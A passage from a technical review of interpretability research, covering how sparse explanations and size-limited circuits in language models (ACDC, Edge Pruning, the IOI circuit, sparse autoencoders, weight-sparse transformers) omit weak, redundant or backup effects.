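The sparse explanations did badly on the forbidden-feature task because they can drop weak effects, as an L1 penalty does. The model often depended on the forbidden feature only slightly, with a score of about 0.05, and the sparse explanation could set that score to zero. One participant noticed that the score was zero even in training examples where the correct answer was that the model had used the feature, and stopped trusting the explanation. For the prediction tasks, by contrast, Nofshin and colleagues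 chose a model that a sparse explanation could describe faithfully. Shorter explanations helped some people under time pressure, but only in this case, where they could be short without leaving out effects that mattered.

### Catching errors and relying on the model

Making a model easier to predict may not make its mistakes easier to correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. This comparison pools the two-feature and eight-feature models, so it shows harm from displaying coefficients, not an effect of how many were displayed. The difference almost disappeared in a later experiment, where people saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual.

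On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by copying the model's price estimate than by adjusting it. Seeing the two-feature model's coefficients helped people predict the model's output, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden.

Other studies of reliance have mixed results, and few of them vary the length of explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 100 people in which larger explanations slowed responses and lowered satisfaction. It also describes a study of over 1,500 people in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's decisions, including wrong ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work in which easily digestible explanations reduced over-reliance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a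 study of tutors and crowd workers, highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect on over-reliance.

Two studies suggest that having an explanation at all can affect reliance, but neither identifies a best length. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding a written explanation raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, without measurably reducing how often people overrode wrong advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often than a bare prediction did, but did not make them more accurate.

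### Shortening only the display

A method can compute a full explanation and show only the most important parts, instead of penalising size during the computation. This keeps a record of what the display leaves out. In the earlier model with one large feature and ten small ones, an explanation computed with an L1 penalty of 0.03 contains only the large feature. A method that computed every contribution could show the same feature and note that ten others, at 0.05 each, supply the other half of the output.

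Readers may draw their own conclusions about what a short explanation leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 people accurate explanations of simple models and asked them to judge statements, some of which the explanation supported and some of which it did not address. Feature-importance explanations were among the easiest to understand, but people were also especially likely to read unsupported claims into them, and those who did so tended to be overconfident. A short explanation can therefore mislead people even when it is accurate.

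Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's *Inside Ockham's Razor* found in three studies with 982 people that people tend to ignore causes listed as absent in an explanation. Suppose A alone, or B and C together, would produce the observed effects, and each cause is independently present 80% of the time. "A, but not B or C" then has a prior probability of 3.2%, compared with 12.8% for "B and C, but not A". Someone who ignores the absences compares 80% for A with 64% for B and C, and wrongly prefers A. This bias shrank when the absences were needed to produce the effects, or when the researchers described the absences as causes of something else.

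These experiments concern everyday causes, but they suggest that a note should say what the hidden parts do, not just that they exist. For the restaurant review, the note could say that "dreadful" would also be enough for a negative label, so deleting "awful" would not change it. For a longer list of features, it could give the number hidden, their combined contribution and the largest single one. A compliance officer also needs to see any use of a forbidden feature, however low it ranks. Shen and colleagues likewise recommend telling users about the risks of omission, since their own selections left out 50–90% of each review.

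Shortening the display works only if the full explanation is right. Scoring words one at a time would still give zero to both "awful" and "dreadful", and a combined contribution can mislead when features interact. Ranking also fails when many parts matter equally. Suppose a model checks whether red edges outnumber blue ones, and a graph has sixty red and forty blue. Any choice of ten edges to display would be arbitrary, and a sentence stating the two counts would be shorter and more complete.

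## Does the same bias affect circuits found in language models?

Researchers can also treat a language model as a graph. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each word. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read. The graph has an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output, or about 32,000 edges in total.

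A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that performs one task. Finding one is also subgraph selection, but the graph represents the model's computation instead of its input. To test a circuit, researchers keep the edges inside it and replace the values passed along the others, often with values from a "corrupted" prompt that has a different answer.

### Three ways to limit a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated a search that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works back towards the input, trying to remove each edge in turn. Let $H$ be the current subgraph and $D(H)$ the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the subgraph's. ACDC removes an edge $e$ for good if

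$$D(H\setminus e)-D(H)<\tau.$$

ACDC's threshold $\tau$ acts like an L0 penalty of $\tau$ per edge. For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found.

ACDC's rule can miss evidence that is redundant or spread across many edges. If either of two edges is enough, ACDC removes whichever it tries first and keeps the other. Small losses can also add up, as they can under GNNExplainer's penalty per edge. At $\tau=0.01$, a hundred removals that each add 0.009 would bring the divergence to 0.9. By comparison, the divergence is only 0.69 when the full model is certain of one name and the circuit gives that name and another equal probability.

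*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced Edge Pruning, which learns a soft mask over all the edges at once. It uses the same hard-concrete sampling as GraphMask, with an L0 term that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. A low mask value blends in the corrupted activation. With 96.6% of edges removed on one task, the divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning and 0.92 for ACDC. Some of the divergence that seems to result from a circuit's small size is therefore due to a poor search.

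Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small, on true-or-false logic puzzles. A circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges answered 79.25% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. But the two gave the same answer on only 90% of the puzzles, so they were often wrong about different ones. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit that reproduces all of a model's outputs can misrepresent how the model computes them.

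Attribution graphs apply the limit last. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues compute a graph for a single prompt, whose nodes are "features" that a second network has learned to extract from the model. They score each node by its influence on the output along all paths, then prune the weakest nodes and edges. These are the results for one prompt that asks for an acronym:

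| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for. Reporting it next to the graph lets readers estimate how much is missing, which they cannot do from a mask alone.

However, the graph includes only features that are active on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when the model recognises a name. If the model wrongly answers a question about an unfamiliar person, it may be because a "can't answer" feature was inactive, and the graph leaves out inactive features by default.

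### Mary, John and the backup heads

The most studied circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this circuit in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. The S-inhibition heads use this information to steer attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

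Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$. $F$ is the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong names when everything outside the circuit is turned off.

- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small for every set of heads $K$ inside $C$.
- **Minimality:** for every head $v$ in $C$, there is some $K$ for which $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

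The first criterion is what earlier sections call sufficiency, so "recovery" is a clearer name for the score. Completeness is stricter because the circuit and the model must also respond the same way when parts are removed. Suppose a circuit for the restaurant review contains a detector for "awful" but not the one for "dreadful". It recovers the negative label, but removing the "awful" detector from both the circuit and the model changes only the circuit's label.

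Something similar happened in GPT-2 small when Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers. The score gap fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit, along with "negative name movers", which lower the score of the correct name.

The full circuit came within 13% of the model's score. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 3%, so a search that rewards recovery and penalises size would choose the simpler one. But the simpler circuit did worse on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. Even the full circuit was incomplete. A search for the $K$ with the largest discrepancy found one of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score gap, and the simpler circuit did about as badly.

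Whether the explanation should include the backups depends on its purpose. They do little on an ordinary run, so a circuit without them is a fair account of how the model usually produces "Mary", but someone who wants to stop the model from doing so needs to know about them.

### What later work found about this circuit

Later studies suggest that the backups are already active to some degree in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that the direct contribution of one backup, head 10.6, rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers were off. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to two negative heads. These heads push down names that the name movers push up, so removing the name movers also removes some of the opposition. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is already present in the intact model, and that some apparent repair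 is the opposition weakening when the name movers are removed.

If so, a search that omits the negative heads leaves out something the model does on every run. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed these heads when it optimised the difference between the two names' logits. This makes sense because removing a head that works against the right answer improves that score. When ACDC optimised KL divergence instead, it found them only at very small thresholds.

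Redundancy causes similar omissions in general. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces incompleteness to "OR gates", where any one of several inputs is enough. Standard searches often find only some of these inputs, and can find different ones on different runs. Searches can also miss parts that work together. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* reports that attribution patching, a fast method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients, drops the S-inhibition heads when the circuit has to be very small.

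"The IOI circuit" may also be more than one circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of the task, for example with three people instead of two, and kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit for each. They compared the circuits for 21 pairs of variants across three models. In 3 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 14, only one of the two did, and in 4, neither did.

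Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for different versions of a task. The 5% cap could also explain some of the failures, if it cut edges that matter little for one variant but are important for another.

They also showed that a small circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found for addition recovered −17% of the model's score on a task about which object is in which box, and a circuit found for the box task recovered 12% on addition. A circuit of the same size, found using a mixture of the two tasks, recovered 92% on addition and 70% on the box task.

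Circuits can also look different even when the mechanism is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC 75 times on a copying task in five models, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits differed, even between runs on words of similar frequency. But in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Many of the remaining edges were apparently interchangeable, so which ones ACDC selected was largely arbitrary. Running each circuit on the other conditions, as both studies did, is therefore more informative than counting shared edges.

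### Switching off the rest of the model

The 87% recovery of the IOI circuit is specific to one way of switching off the other heads. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each of these heads with its average at each word position over prompts with three unrelated names. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable choices. They replaced edges instead of whole heads, used values from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average, or ignored word positions. Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

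The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with specific edges at specific positions, gave a median well above 100%. A circuit that outperforms the model must omit something that works against the answer. Results also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit can behave unlike the model on many prompts even when the average is good.

Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer, built from a known program, to show that the correct circuit depends on what replaces an edge's values. The program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing that edge's values with those from another prompt changes nothing, so the smallest circuit omits the edge, but replacing them with zeros destroys the position information, so the smallest circuit must include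 the edge. Three search methods had seemed to fail on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was based on the same kind of replacement as the search.

Keeping every outgoing edge of each component in a circuit, not just the edges that the search selected, is another, less subtle way to inflate the circuit's score. Many studies do this, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A diagram of only the selected edges then omits much of the circuit that was scored.

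### The last ten percent

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) measures how large a circuit must be to recover nearly all of a model's behaviour on the IOI task. Elimadi fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 small with ordinary training and another with adversarial training, which adds small, deliberately harmful changes to the word representations. Both models chose the right name more than 99% of the time. Elimadi then ranked all 32,491 edges with a gradient-based method and added them in order. The table gives the first tested circuit size that reached each level of recovery.

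| Recovery | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

With ordinary training, 3% of the edges recovered 85% of the behaviour, but recovering 95% took almost half of the edges. Rai and colleagues give 80% as the usual target for circuit studies, which in this model is just below the point where the number of edges needed rises steeply. A researcher who stopped at 80% would find a fairly compact circuit and would not see how many more edges contribute to the rest of the behaviour.

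The tail may partly reflect a poor ranking, since ranking a useful edge too low makes the circuit look larger than it needs to be. This is plausible because Edge Pruning outperforms gradient-based ranking. But Elimadi used the same method on both models, and the adversarially trained one needed only an eighth as many edges as the other at 95%. The size of a sufficient circuit seems to depend on the model as well as the search method, and no single size limit would suit both models.

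Circuits in larger models can contain a small share of the graph's edges and still be too large to interpret. *GKnow* (2026) studies gender in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and looks for circuits that recover 80% of performance. It describes even a circuit of 100,000 edges as quite small, because that is under 7% of all edges.

A circuit can also be incomplete and still contain irrelevant parts. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) searched down to single neurons and found that many neurons inside "important" components were irrelevant to the task. A circuit made of whole components includes those neurons even if it omits every backup head.

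### Sparse features as nodes

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many recent circuits use learned features as nodes instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few of them. In the L1 version, it minimises

$$\Big\|x-\sum_i a_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i,\qquad a_i\ge 0.$$

The sparsity assumption therefore applies before anyone selects a circuit. Elimadi's SAEs, for example, have 12,288 features, and he directly fixed the average number active on each token (a word or part of a word) at 32 instead of using an L1 penalty.

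The L1 penalty removes weak features and shrinks the others, as it does with mask values. At $\lambda=0.4$, a lone feature of unit length and strength 1 gets an activation of 0.8, and one of strength 0.15 gets zero. Weak features are then missing from any circuit built on the SAE, and even a careful search can't recover them.

Ameisen and colleagues list shrinkage among the known flaws of SAEs. They extract features with a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input, and use a penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent. This penalty levels off as an activation grows. For scaled activations of 1, 2 and 3, it is 0.76, 0.96 and almost 1. It therefore puts little downward pressure on strong features but still pushes weak ones down at nearly the full rate.

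Changing the shape of the penalty does not prevent absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose an activation contains "US city" and "New York" as perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Two features, one for each direction, reconstruct it with a total activation of 2. A single "New York" feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of about 1.41. An L1 penalty and a count of active features are both lower for the second solution.

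The general feature then becomes something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles", an example from Ameisen and colleagues. A circuit for a prompt about New York would contain no "US city" node, even if later parts of the model respond to New York being a US city.

A related problem is splitting, where one concept becomes many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They therefore group similar features by hand, which is laborious and probably loses information.

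Other features are dense, meaning they are active on a large share of all tokens. Many researchers have suspected that these features are artefacts of SAE training. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many are real. They removed the directions that the dense features occupied and trained new SAEs on what was left, and few dense features appeared. If training produced dense features regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared.

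This is good evidence that the density comes from the model's activations, though not that the model uses them. For their second line of evidence, which does bear on use, Sun and Stolfo identified dense features that track position in the text, mark parts of speech or regulate how confident the next prediction is. A model could well need such information on most tokens.

Sparsity penalties also discourage dense features. At equal strength, a feature active on half of all tokens adds fifty times as much to an L1 penalty as one active on 1% of them. Dense features persist anyway, which suggests they account for a lot of the activation. Discarding them as noise could remove a real part of the computation.

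An attribution graph represents whatever its features miss as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore could not trace the refusal back to its source, although the graph did show where the explanation was missing.

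### Making the model sparse instead

Another approach is to change the model so that the assumption holds. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

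The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they learned a hard mask over the model's nodes to find the smallest circuit that met a target loss, and froze every other node at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar overall performance. The researchers pruned both kinds of model the same way, so the method's preference for small circuits cannot easily explain the difference.

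One circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early neuron detects quotation marks, another indicates whether they are single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. The nodes are single neurons and channels, which are much smaller units than the attention heads in the IOI circuit.

When Gao and colleagues also removed the circuits and kept the rest of each model, performance on the tasks collapsed. This is the completeness test with $K$ equal to the whole circuit. A full set of backups elsewhere in the model would have preserved performance, so the result is evidence against that kind of redundancy. It does not rule out the mismatches that Wang and colleagues found by removing selected parts of a circuit.

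Gao and colleagues tested a circuit for counting brackets in a different way, by using it to predict a mistake in the complete model. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. But they had edited this circuit by hand, in places removing components that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. They consider the redundancy harmless, although completeness tests are meant to find it.

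For a model of a given size, sparser weights make circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. Sparse models still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect such models to match the capability of frontier models.

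Work on this approach has continued on a small scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one to learn about the dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark from double to single and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that researchers can use a sparse model to identify information that a dense model uses, but not that the dense model has an equally small circuit.
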